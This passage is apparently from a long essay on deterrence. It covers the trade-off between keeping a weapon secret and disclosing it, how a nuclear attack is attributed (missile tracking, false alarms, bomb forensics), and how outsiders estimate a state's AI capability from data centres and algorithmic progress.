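A rival who learns about a weapon may copy it as well as counter it. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised this risk of technological diffusion in an exchange with Green and Long (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020, *Correspondence*). A copy can leave the owner worse off than if it had never built the weapon, whereas a countermeasure only cancels the owner's advantage.

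The US National Security Agency suffered this kind of loss when a group that many observers link to Russia published some of its hacking tools. *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine* (Buchanan, 2017) notes that attackers later used one of them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive malware outbreaks in 2017. The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

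Green and Long's theory can include copying as an expected loss added to the right-hand side of the inequality. This would strengthen the case for secrecy, but how much depends on what the state discloses. The NSA's tools were dangerous because anyone could download and use them. Announcing only that such tools existed would have helped other countries much less.

Secrecy can also make a weapon less effective. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a force may use a weapon badly if it has never practised with it in realistic conditions. Mahnken gives the example of the *mitrailleuse*, an early machine gun that France developed in the 1860s. It was kept so secret that the French army had little chance to learn to use it, and it made little difference in the Franco-Prussian War. According to Green and Long, even in classified war games many players are simply told to assume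 that secret American weapons exist and will work; one designer of these games called such weapons "magic pixie dust".

### Tracking Soviet submarines

Green and Long's main historical evidence comes from American efforts to find Soviet missile submarines. These submarines were noisy, and the US Navy had built an underwater listening system called SOSUS in the 1950s. According to the Naval Submarine League, American forces used SOSUS to decide where to position themselves to track Soviet submarines crossing the ocean. The tracking worked very well in the 1960s, and American leaders kept it secret because they feared the Soviets would make their submarines quieter.

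A spy ring eventually told Moscow, and the Soviets responded as the Americans had feared, by building quieter submarines. Designing and building them took a long time. The foreword to a history by Owen Cote (Cote) dates the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s. The United States took years to recover some of its ability to track Soviet submarines.

This episode qualifies the usual view of submarines as an almost perfect second-strike force. Cote (2019) argues that American missile submarines proved survivable but Soviet ones did not, particularly between 1960 and the mid-1970s. Green and Long made a broader version of this argument earlier, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, which also covers missiles on trucks. A Soviet leader in 1970 could easily have thought his submarines were safe while the Americans knew where many of them were.

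The United States was less secretive about its intention to attack these submarines in a war. The Center for Naval Analyses paper *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concludes that a reasonable analyst would have inferred this intention from official American statements since 1970. In January 1986 the head of the US Navy, Admiral James Watkins, published a wartime strategy that included hunting Soviet missile submarines. Statements like these could worry Moscow without revealing how well the Americans could hear its submarines.

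The Soviets increasingly kept their missile submarines in protected waters near home, which longer-range missiles made possible. Holmes attributes this partly to improvements in Western submarine hunting, but also to a longstanding Soviet preference for defence. It is therefore hard to know how much American disclosure achieved. The Center for Naval Analyses adds that the Soviets may have expected the Americans to hunt their submarines anyway, because the Soviets would have hunted American ones if they could.

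### Showing what stealth aircraft could do

A state can sometimes escape the dilemma by showing what a weapon does but not how it works. This approach suits stealth aircraft well. Their shape and materials reflect very little energy back to a radar, so a rival who knows they exist still has to build better sensors to find them.

Lockheed's first experimental stealth aircraft flew in 1977. On 22 August 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States had a technology that "alters the military balance significantly", but did not disclose any operational aircraft. The F-117 attack aircraft entered service in October 1983, and the Pentagon did not reveal it until 10 November 1988. It displayed the B-2 bomber twelve days later, eight months before the B-2's first flight. Mahnken notes that secrecy may have added 10 to 15% to the B-2's cost.

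The Pentagon also appears to have mixed false technical information with the truth. Green and Long argue that this let the Soviets learn that stealth worked without learning enough to defeat it. In 1988 the CIA found no evidence that the Soviets had a system that could counter stealth. The United States also had an unusually good idea of how slowly the Soviets would respond. Its sources included Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau who spied for the CIA from 1977 to 1985. A 1985 intelligence estimate predicted that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least ten years.

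However, domestic politics shaped the timing. Brown made his announcement partly to answer criticism of President Carter's decision to cancel the B-1 bomber, and the Reagan administration waited until after the 1988 election to reveal the F-117. The programme was also becoming too expensive to hide. The theory of disclosure therefore fits the result better than it fits the decisions that led to it.

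It is also unclear how much stealth added to deterrence. After the F-117 entered service, the Soviet Union increased its air-defence budget by 8% a year, according to Mahnken, which suggests it took the threat seriously. But it had other American bombers to worry about, and the United States already had enough nuclear missiles to destroy it.

Showing an effect while hiding the mechanism also makes cheating easier. In June 1984, after three failures, the United States announced that an experimental interceptor had hit a missile warhead in flight. Mahnken describes this as part of a programme meant to mislead the Soviet Union about American missile defences. For the first three attempts, the organizers had planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, but it missed by too much. For the fourth, they made the target easier for the interceptor's sensors to find. A rival who knows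 such tricks are possible has good reason to ask how a weapon works before believing in it, but the owner cannot safely explain how it works.

### Proof that uses up a cyber weapon

The dilemma is especially severe for cyber weapons, which often depend on a flaw in the target's software that lets an intruder give it commands. A state that wants to prove it can shut down a rival's power grid could send the rival a file from the grid's control computers, or briefly turn off a substation. The rival's engineers would then have a reason to search for the intruder, and perhaps enough evidence to find the flaw. Once they patched it, the state could no longer use it to carry out the threat. A nuclear test does not have this problem, because learning that a bomb works does not help the rival stop it.

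A state might therefore try to show general skill without revealing a particular flaw it could exploit. It could attack one country and let others draw conclusions. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, made many governments take American cyber capabilities seriously. Mahnken suggests that a state may acquire a reputation for having more secret weapons if it has repeatedly revealed them. Such a reputation makes rivals worry about what they have missed, but it does not show that anyone can get into their power grids or missile bases today. It is much more useful for threatening damage of some kind than for threatening a specific system.

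A state that holds many software flaws in reserve can reveal one as proof of its capability and lose little. If each flaw has an independent 30% chance of still working when needed, a state with ten has a 97% chance that at least one will work, and revealing one lowers this only to 96%. If a state has only one flaw, revealing it lowers the chance from 30% to zero. AI systems that search for flaws could enlarge these reserves, or help defenders find and fix the flaws in them.

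The flaws may not be independent, though. A rival that finds one intruder may check the whole network, change its passwords and disconnect its most important machines. If this lowered each of the nine remaining flaws' chance of working from 30% to 10%, the chance that at least one would work would fall to 61%. The rival also cannot count the remaining flaws, and has no more reason to believe that there are nine than that there are none.

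A disclosed cyber weapon stays useful longer when its targets are slow to patch. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the outbreak, but many organizations had not installed it. NotPetya exploited the same flaw a month later. Industrial equipment can take even longer to patch, because its operators may have to stop production to update it. In Green and Long's terms, these targets are slow rivals, so a state can sometimes reveal a weapon against them without losing it immediately. But a government that has just learned that an enemy can disable its missiles has a much stronger reason to act than a hospital that has put off a software update.

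Evidence from leaks suggests that many targets do respond. The political scientist Joshua Rovner argued that Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA caused little lasting damage. Buchanan disagrees, pointing out that technology companies built encryption into more of their products after Snowden's disclosures, and that Brazil began laying its own undersea cables. These measures mostly make it harder to intercept messages, and Buchanan notes that encryption does little to stop someone who has already broken into a computer. The leaks therefore show that disclosure can provoke a wide response, but not that it makes every kind of cyber weapon useless.

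These exceptions make cyber deterrence possible in some cases, especially for a state with many ways into slow-moving targets. They help least when the threat has to be precise, or when the threatened damage is too small to deter a rival who doubts the threat.

### A hidden advantage in a nuclear crisis

A secret cyber weapon can also undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent, a danger Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay examine in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017). Nuclear states can usually advertise their weapons, which helps each side understand what it would lose in a war. But a state that has broken into its rival's nuclear command system must keep the breach secret, or the rival will repair the system. In a crisis, the intruder may then think it can prevent retaliation while the rival still believes its own deterrent is secure, so each has reason to expect the other to back down.

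Suppose retaliation would do 1,000 units of damage and the defender thinks it has an 80% chance of being able to retaliate. The defender believes its rival faces an expected punishment of 800. But the rival has secretly found a way to block the launch order and is 95% confident it will work. The rival therefore puts the chance of retaliation at 4%, for an expected punishment of 40.

That is still enough to discourage an attack for a gain of 10. But if the rival fears that the defender is about to strike first, and thinks that preventing this would be worth 100, it has reason to attack, and the defender does not know that its deterrent has failed. Revealing the cyber weapon might frighten the defender into making concessions, but the defender might also close the gap, move its missiles, or give local commanders permission to fire.

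Together, CANOPY WING and Perimeter could have been even more dangerous. If East German sources described CANOPY WING correctly, the United States was developing a secret way to disrupt Soviet nuclear command at about the time the Soviet Union was building a secret system to launch its missiles if that command fell silent. If an American president had attacked in 1985, expecting the loss of Soviet communications to prevent retaliation, that loss might have met one of Perimeter's conditions for launching a retaliatory strike.

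## Identifying who launched a nuclear attack

A state whose weapons survive a first strike still needs to know whom to retaliate against. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act. During the Cold War, this seemed the easiest condition of deterrence to meet, because both superpowers expected an attack by ballistic missile, and a ballistic missile can be traced to its launch point, which strategists call its "return address".

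### Tracing a missile to its launch site

A ballistic missile burns its engines only for the first few minutes of flight. Infrared sensors on satellites can detect the hot exhaust against the Earth, and the first sighting shows roughly where the missile was launched. Once the engines stop, the missile coasts along part of an ellipse. A computer can calculate the whole ellipse from the missile's position and velocity at one moment, then trace it forward to the target and back to the launch site, correcting for the time when the engines were burning. An error of a tenth of a degree in the direction of flight, traced back over 2,000 kilometres, would put the estimated launch site about 3.5 kilometres to one side of the true one.

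Electronics World's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System* described this calculation in 1960, the year the first of three large American warning radars opened in Greenland, though warning satellites took longer to enter service.

| American system | What it detects | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic Missile Early Warning System | Missiles in flight, by radar | Greenland 1960, Alaska 1961, England 1963 |
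| MIDAS test satellites | Heat from missile engines | First clear success in 1963 |
| Defense Support Program satellites | The same, from a fixed point above the equator | Launches from 1970 to 2007 |
| Space-Based Infrared System | The same, with newer sensors | First dedicated satellite in 2011 |

The three radars could give 15 minutes' warning of an attack, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Richelson (2013) writes in *Space-Based Early Warning* that some officials feared bright clouds would confuse the satellites' sensors. In 1961 a Pentagon group under Jack Ruina reported that nobody could predict whether a useful system would be possible within ten years. In May 1963 the MIDAS 7 satellite detected test launches of two kinds of American missile, including one designed for submarines. Further tests in 1966 aimed to locate launch points to within eight to ten miles, which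 is close enough to identify the country of launch almost anywhere on land.

According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the United States now has five main warning radars, which can detect an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch. Warning teams compare the radar data with infrared data because the two depend on different physics, so they are less likely to go wrong for the same reason.

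### Half an hour to decide

Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the American coast might take only half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes how officials would use those 30 minutes.

| Minutes after a Russian launch | What happens |
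|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are |
| 4 to 9 | Officials notify the president |
| 10 to 15 | Radars confirm the attack |
| 17 | The president chooses a response |
| 22 to 27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |
| 35 to 40 | American submarines begin to fire |

On this schedule, a submarine missile with a 15-minute flight would land before the president had chosen a response. Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's land-based missiles, saw this problem in the 1960s. The National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019) cites a 1968 history from the command suggesting that firing on warning was the best military response to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos.

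The pressure to respond quickly comes from missiles in silos, because a state that must fire its weapons before they are destroyed has to trust its first sensor readings. Submarines in Blair's timeline start firing only after the first warheads have landed, and they could wait much longer. A state with a secure second-strike force can therefore spend days establishing who attacked it.

### False alarms

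On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars did not confirm the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for engine exhaust. American sceptics had feared that US satellites might make a similar mistake.

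On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a large rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but it flew like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear launch. Within minutes the operators could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen. Accounts differ on how close Russia came to firing.

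In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported a missile launch from the United States that had not happened. In 1995 Russian radar operators detected a real rocket and were roughly right about where it had come from, but they misidentified it.

A warning of nuclear attack is much more reliable when a second kind of sensor confirms it. Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of a real attack is one in 100,000 and the chance of a false satellite alarm is one in 1,000. Even if the satellites never miss a real attack, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being genuine. If radars with the same error rate, and no faults in common with the satellites, also report an attack, the chance rises to about 91%.

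A severe crisis can make a satellite alarm as credible as confirmation from a second sensor would, if the chance of an attack that day is already one in 100. Operators are therefore most likely to believe a false alarm when a mistake would be most dangerous. The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov received in 1983 came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reports critics' argument that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War and that a president who had responded to one within 30 minutes would have started a global nuclear war.

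### A launch from the open ocean

A missile launched from Siberia can be traced to Russia by its launch point, but the launch point alone doesn't show which country fired a missile from the Atlantic. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, China and India all have submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and the first four use the Atlantic. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided there, apparently because neither had detected the other.

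The brightness of a missile's exhaust and the length of each engine burn can help identify the model. That might distinguish a Russian missile from a French one, but it would not tell a British missile from an American one, since both navies use the Trident. An innocent government could bring its submarines home to show that no missile was missing, but doing so during a crisis would expose the weapons it relies on to retaliate.

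Low-flying cruise missiles may leave even less evidence. Blair thinks stealthy Russian cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected. The victim would first learn of the attack from the explosion, and would have to investigate it much as it would a smuggled bomb.

### What bomb debris can reveal

Nuclear forensics is the attempt to trace a bomb or its material to a source by measuring what it contains. After an explosion, aircraft would collect radioactive dust and ground teams would gather fallout, including the glass that forms when a fireball melts soil. Laboratories would dissolve the samples, separate the chemical elements, and measure the amount of each isotope.

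The first results concern the bomb's fuel, some of which survives in the debris because a bomb never splits all of its uranium or plutonium. If the fuel is uranium, its mix of isotopes shows how highly it was enriched, and traces of uranium-236 suggest that some of it had been in a reactor. If it is plutonium, the share of plutonium-240 shows how the reactor was run, because this isotope builds up the longer reactor fuel stays inside. Weapons-grade plutonium contains less than about 7% plutonium-240.

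Chemists can then compare the products of fission with the leftover fuel to estimate what share of the fuel split. This says something about the bomb's design. Splitting one kilogram releases about 17.5 kilotons of energy, so each kiloton uses up about 0.057 kilograms:

**share of fuel split = 0.057 × yield in kilotons ÷ kilograms of fuel**

The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons from 64 kilograms of uranium, so about 1.3% of its fuel split. The Nagasaki bomb released about 21 kilotons from roughly 6 kilograms of plutonium, which implies that about 20% of it split. The true share was a little lower because some of the energy came from natural uranium around the core. A very low share would point to a crude bomb, and signs of fusion fuel would point to an experienced nuclear state. If investigators know the yield from the blast damage, they can also use the share that split to estimate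 how much fuel the bomb contained.

All this takes time. In 1949, twenty days passed between the WB-29's flight and Truman's announcement. Laboratories today could probably identify the main fuel within days, but reconstructing the bomb in detail might take weeks or months.

Investigators also need something to compare the measurements with. If they find that 5% of the plutonium was plutonium-240, they can't identify its source unless they know which reactors produce plutonium like that. American analysts obtained debris from Soviet and Chinese atmospheric tests, but North Korea has tested only underground, where rock traps most of the debris. A government could provide samples in advance so it could later prove its innocence, but the samples would reveal details of how it makes its weapons. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security applies here too.

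Even a perfect match between bomb debris and a known source of nuclear material identifies only who made the material, and someone else may have used it. If investigators recover no debris, they may be unable to agree on who, if anyone, exploded a bomb, as happened after a US satellite detected a flash in 1979.

### Could a state give terrorists a bomb and stay hidden?

The fear that a government might arm terrorists and escape blame helped justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, describes a similar concern in the 1960s, when American analysts considered whether communists supported by Beijing might smuggle a bomb into the United States. They concluded that China would be unlikely to risk devastating retaliation.

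To test the fear that states might give nuclear weapons to terrorists, the political scientists Lieber and Press examined how often ordinary terrorist attacks were traced to the group responsible. Their paper, *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), uses the Global Terrorism Database. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013) puts their sample at more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008.

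| Attacks | Share traced to a group |
|---|---|
| All attacks | 40 to 45% |
| 0 to 4 deaths | 40% |
| More than 100 deaths | 73% |
| 10 or more deaths, in the United States or a major ally | 97% (36 of 37) |

They think this is because governments search much harder after a terrible attack, and they expect a nuclear explosion would set off the largest search in history.

Lieber and Press then considered how investigators could trace the group to its sponsor. They argued that a government would entrust a nuclear bomb only to a capable group it had worked with for years, and that investigators would already know about that relationship. Most terrorist groups had only one or two state sponsors. Of the countries that sponsored terrorism, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make a bomb.

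On this account, forensics matters less than people assume. Replying to readers of *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), a summary of the study, Press accepted that matching isotopes requires a good library of samples and that pessimists had found gaps in the American one. But he said that intercepted communications and informants have usually solved such cases, and that the United States had firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, the Belfer Center policy brief that accompanied the study, urged American officials to stop playing down their ability to find the culprit, since this might encourage an attack. However, officials could claim this ability whether or not they had it, so the record of solved cases is better evidence.

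It is debatable how far that record applies to a nuclear attack. The 97% figure comes from only 37 cases. If they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to nearly 100%. One reader asked how many of the attributions came from groups that admitted responsibility. Terrorists often want publicity, but a group protecting a nuclear sponsor would have good reason to keep quiet. The figures also measure how often someone named a culprit, not how often the evidence would have justified a war.

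The number of suspects has also grown. In 2017 the United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and by mid-2025 Iran had over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for several bombs if enriched further. Three suspects is still a short list, but investigators could no longer identify the supplier simply by ruling out everyone else.

These objections weaken Lieber and Press's conclusion less than they might seem to. Suppose a leader values a successful secret attack at 10 units and fears retaliation worth 1,000. The victim is certainly able to retaliate, but would do so only half the time even after correctly identifying the sponsor. The attack then makes sense only if the chance of identification is below 2%. Even the 40% identification rate for the smallest attacks is twenty times that, so the conclusion holds even if their figures are off by a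 large margin.

A handoff from a state is only one way for terrorists to get a bomb. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) argues that terrorists are more likely to steal uranium and build a bomb themselves, and the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) also considers a homemade device the likelier threat. Leah raises the case of a renegade scientist such as A. Q. Khan, who sold Pakistani nuclear technology abroad. Press's reply to a similar point about rogue officials was that no sane leader would stake his country on his enemies believing such an excuse. That is a good reason for a leader not to plan a handoff, but it does not help a victim decide whom to punish after a real theft.

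### Starting a war between two others

A catalytic war is one that a third party provokes between two others, usually by attacking one of them and letting it blame the other. Cold War strategists worried that a smaller nuclear state might do this to the superpowers. This would be very difficult with a land-based missile, because its launch site can be identified, so the third party would need a submarine, a smuggled bomb, or some way to deceive the victim's sensors.

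Lieber and Press argue that a short list of suspects makes an attack easier to solve, but it also helps someone who wants to start a war by misleading the victim. If a nuclear bomb exploded in an American city during a confrontation with Russia, many people would suspect Russia even without forged evidence. A Russian denial would not help much, since a guilty government would also deny responsibility. And if Russian leaders expected the Americans to blame them anyway, they might be tempted to strike first.

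The United States and the Soviet Union tried to reduce this danger in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war. The agreement gave each side a way to explain an incident, but the other side might not believe the explanation. Having time to investigate is better protection, because a catalytic attack works only if the victim retaliates before it discovers the mistake. A government whose submarines are safe can wait for the debris analysis without losing its ability to retaliate.

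According to the National Academies, near-certain attribution and punishment are likely to deter some groups, but others want to provoke retaliation to start a wider war, and may care little about being caught. These include ISIS and American "accelerationists", extremists who want to hasten the collapse of society. Better attribution cannot deter such groups, but it can keep their victims from attacking the wrong country.

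### Settling responsibility in advance

A government can also announce before any attack whom it will hold responsible. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy revealed that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. According to Teaching American History's *Speech Announcing the Quarantine Against Cuba*, he said the United States would regard any nuclear missile fired from the island at any country in the Americas "as an attack by the Soviet Union on the United States" and would retaliate in full against the Soviet Union.

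Without this declaration, a launch from Cuba might have left US officials unsure whether Fidel Castro, a local Soviet officer or the Kremlin had given the order. Kennedy made the answer irrelevant by holding the Soviet Union responsible whoever gave it. Milestone Documents' *Report to the American People on the Soviet Arms Buildup in Cuba* interprets the speech as turning the crisis into a confrontation between the two superpowers, with the Cubans hardly a party to it. Khrushchev could no longer hope to escape punishment by blaming an ally, so he had a strong reason to keep the missiles under tight control. Because Kennedy spoke on national television, backing down would also have hurt him politically, which made the threat more believable in Fearon's sense.

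Someone in Cuba could have drawn the United States and the Soviet Union into a nuclear war that neither government had chosen. Teaching American History's *Radio and Television Report to the American People on the Soviet Arms* states that the Soviet commander had authority to use the nuclear weapons on the island to defend it, and that the American generals who wanted to attack did not know this. Historians disagree about how much authority he had once the crisis began. Kennedy's wording also did not clearly cover a short-range nuclear weapon fired at American troops landing in Cuba.

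Kennedy had declared that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack, whoever fired it. This policy could not establish whether a launch had happened. On 28 October 1962, operators of a radar in New Jersey that the Americans had turned toward Cuba reported a missile heading for Tampa, Florida. No explosion followed. The operators had been misled by a test tape simulating an attack, which was running just as a satellite came over the horizon.

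Presidents have since used milder versions of the same method against smuggled bombs. After North Korea's first test in October 2006, George W. Bush said that the United States would hold North Korea "fully accountable" if it transferred nuclear weapons or material to other states or to terrorists. Under this policy, the United States would not have to prove that North Korea's leaders ordered a particular attack, but investigators would still need to show that the material came from North Korea.

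In 2008, the political scientist Graham Allison asked whether leaders would guard their nuclear weapons better if they expected to be held responsible even for stolen ones. They probably would, but the same rule could discourage them from reporting a theft. A report would give others a chance to find the bomb, but it would also confirm which government to punish if the bomb were used before they found it.

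## What outsiders can learn about a state's AI capability

A government that wants to judge a rival's AI capability has to learn how much computing power the rival has, what its best models can do, and what its armed forces could achieve with them. Good evidence about one of these may reveal little about the others. Computing power depends on chips, electricity and buildings, which outsiders can often see. A model is a computer file, and the building that houses it looks the same whether or not the model can break into a military network. The model's value in a war depends on targets and defences that even its owner may know little about.

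### Reading a data centre from above

Companies train their most capable models by running tens of thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months. The chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, uses such photographs to estimate how much electricity a site's computers can draw. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and fans, and use manufacturers' specifications to work out how much heat they can remove. They then calculate:

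**electricity for computing = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, offered a way to check the first step. From seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, Epoch's model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit gave the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, every 3 gallons a minute removes 4,396 watts of heat, which makes:

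**144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 = 212 million watts, or 212 MW**

Elsewhere the model's results were 77% to 118% of Epoch's figures from other evidence, though Epoch had adjusted the model using some of the same data.

When analysts know how many chips a site has, they can skip the fans and multiply by the electricity that each chip's server draws. They did this for Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it has to file a document describing its business, and SpaceX's filing gave the electricity used by three batches of servers at the site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) adds 14% for other computing equipment:

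**(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 = 946 MW**

By June 2026 the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW and generating equipment for about 900 MW. The photographs therefore support the estimate, but most of its precision comes from the company's disclosure, and a state would not file one for a secret military data centre.

In September 2026 Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracked. By November a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, had passed it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For Colossus 2 that means a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 MW, so it could easily still be the larger site.

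This is still accurate enough to expose a large exaggeration. In January, Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* reported Musk's announcement that Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt-scale (1,000 MW) cluster. Epoch puts the site at 239 MW that month, and Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling. Satellite images also exposed Khrushchev's exaggerated claim to be mass-producing missiles, but only after the United States had built a secret satellite programme. Epoch buys its images from commercial suppliers, and FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that another firm, SemiAnalysis, sells a similar model to companies. A country without spy satellites can therefore do much of this work.

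China's sites are harder to assess because fewer public documents are available to compare with the satellite photographs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) examines photographs of a data centre in Inner Mongolia for coloured smears around the cooling fans, water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside. The smears show that a fan is spinning, because many satellites photograph different colours a fraction of a second apart.

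| | Colossus 2 | Huawei Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for computing | 946 MW | 170 MW |
| Computing capacity, as a number of Nvidia H100 chips | 1,112,000 | 81,000 |
| Capacity per MW | about 1,180 | about 480 |

Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's electricity, but Epoch AI estimates that it has only 7% of the computing capacity, because Epoch thinks the site uses Huawei chips that do less computing per watt. Analysts cannot see the chips, so they inferred the type from who owns the site and which chips were available. Anyone who assumed that Horinger had the same chips as Colossus 2 would overestimate its capacity by a factor of about two and a half. On 6 November, analysts cut their estimate for the site from 89,000 H100 equivalents to 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

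The count has larger gaps. Epoch thinks its database covers about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, but the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 78%. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious fans outside. Analysts once mistook one kind of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the error only because the figure was absurd for a building of that size. Old pictures also mislead because capacity grows quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

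Outsiders learn some things from people rather than images. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of about one gigawatt that people familiar with the project told reporters about. Even a perfect count of chips would not show who was using them or for what. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a rule requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

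### From computing power to capability

Outsiders cannot reliably infer what a rival's models can do from its chips alone, because the computation needed to reach a given capability falls every year as researchers find better training methods and prepare better data. Most researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it as the factor by which the required training computation falls in a year.

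Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 standard tests. They then assumed that:

**capability = k × ln(training computation) + b**

Here *k* measures how much capability rises with more computation, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. From three families of models, each built with one recipe at several sizes, they estimated *k* at 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in computation is therefore:

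**e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times**

Because *k* is in the exponent, small errors in it change the answer a lot. If *k* were 0.12 and everything else stayed the same, the answer would be 12. Results for the three families ranged from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

Other researchers disagree just as widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants international limits on AI development. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match an earlier model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. An earlier paper by Ho and others, which used data up to 2023, put the factor at about 3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates that run from 1.1 to 300 when their margins of error are included. Its own best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between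 2 and 50.

The table shows how long a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have to wait before it could train a model as good as the leader's present one, assuming it learned of new methods as soon as anyone else.

| Estimate | Yearly saving | Months until a tenth of the computation is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier paper by Ho and others | 3 times | 25 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 15 |
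| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 12 |
| MIRI, low | 16 times | 10 |
| MIRI, high | 60 times | 7 |

The leading state would have advanced further by then. But if a particular capability were dangerous enough, reaching it late might suffice for a weaker state.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that progress can look unlimited when researchers compare new models with one old design and non-existent when they compare them with another. It also finds that some of the biggest improvements save more computation in larger training runs. The modern transformer design needed 6.3 times less computation than an older one in a tiny run, and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. If that pattern holds, a state with few chips gains less from a new method than a state with many. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance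 capabilities* describes work at the University of Chicago that also suggests chips matter, because the largest past advances took a lot of computing power to develop and test. So outsiders can still learn something about a state's AI capability from its chips. However, the estimated savings at the scale of today's models are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude from small experiments.

A state can also benefit from someone else's computing power. In distillation, developers train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training computation. A state that stole a finished model would need only enough chips to run it, since the training is already done.

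The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how badly outsiders can misjudge a competitor. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether good models needed so many chips. DeepSeek had reported training V3, the model R1 was built on, on 2,048 Nvidia chips. With their servers, these would draw about 3 MW, far less than the sites Epoch generally tracks, which will reach about 100 MW.

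That comparison makes DeepSeek look better than it should, because it leaves out earlier experiments and any other chips the company owned. Average algorithmic progress also explains little of the surprise. At a rate of 10 times a year, it would have cut the necessary computation by about half in the four months between OpenAI's preview of o1 and the release of R1. There had been warnings, since DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November 2024 and published V3 in December, but most people outside the field paid little attention, much as the CIA had overlooked its own agents' reports before the Soviet test of 1949.

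Outsiders soon learned what R1 could do because DeepSeek published the model itself, and anyone with suitable computers could test it. A military programme would have no reason to publish its models.

### Why tests of the same model disagree

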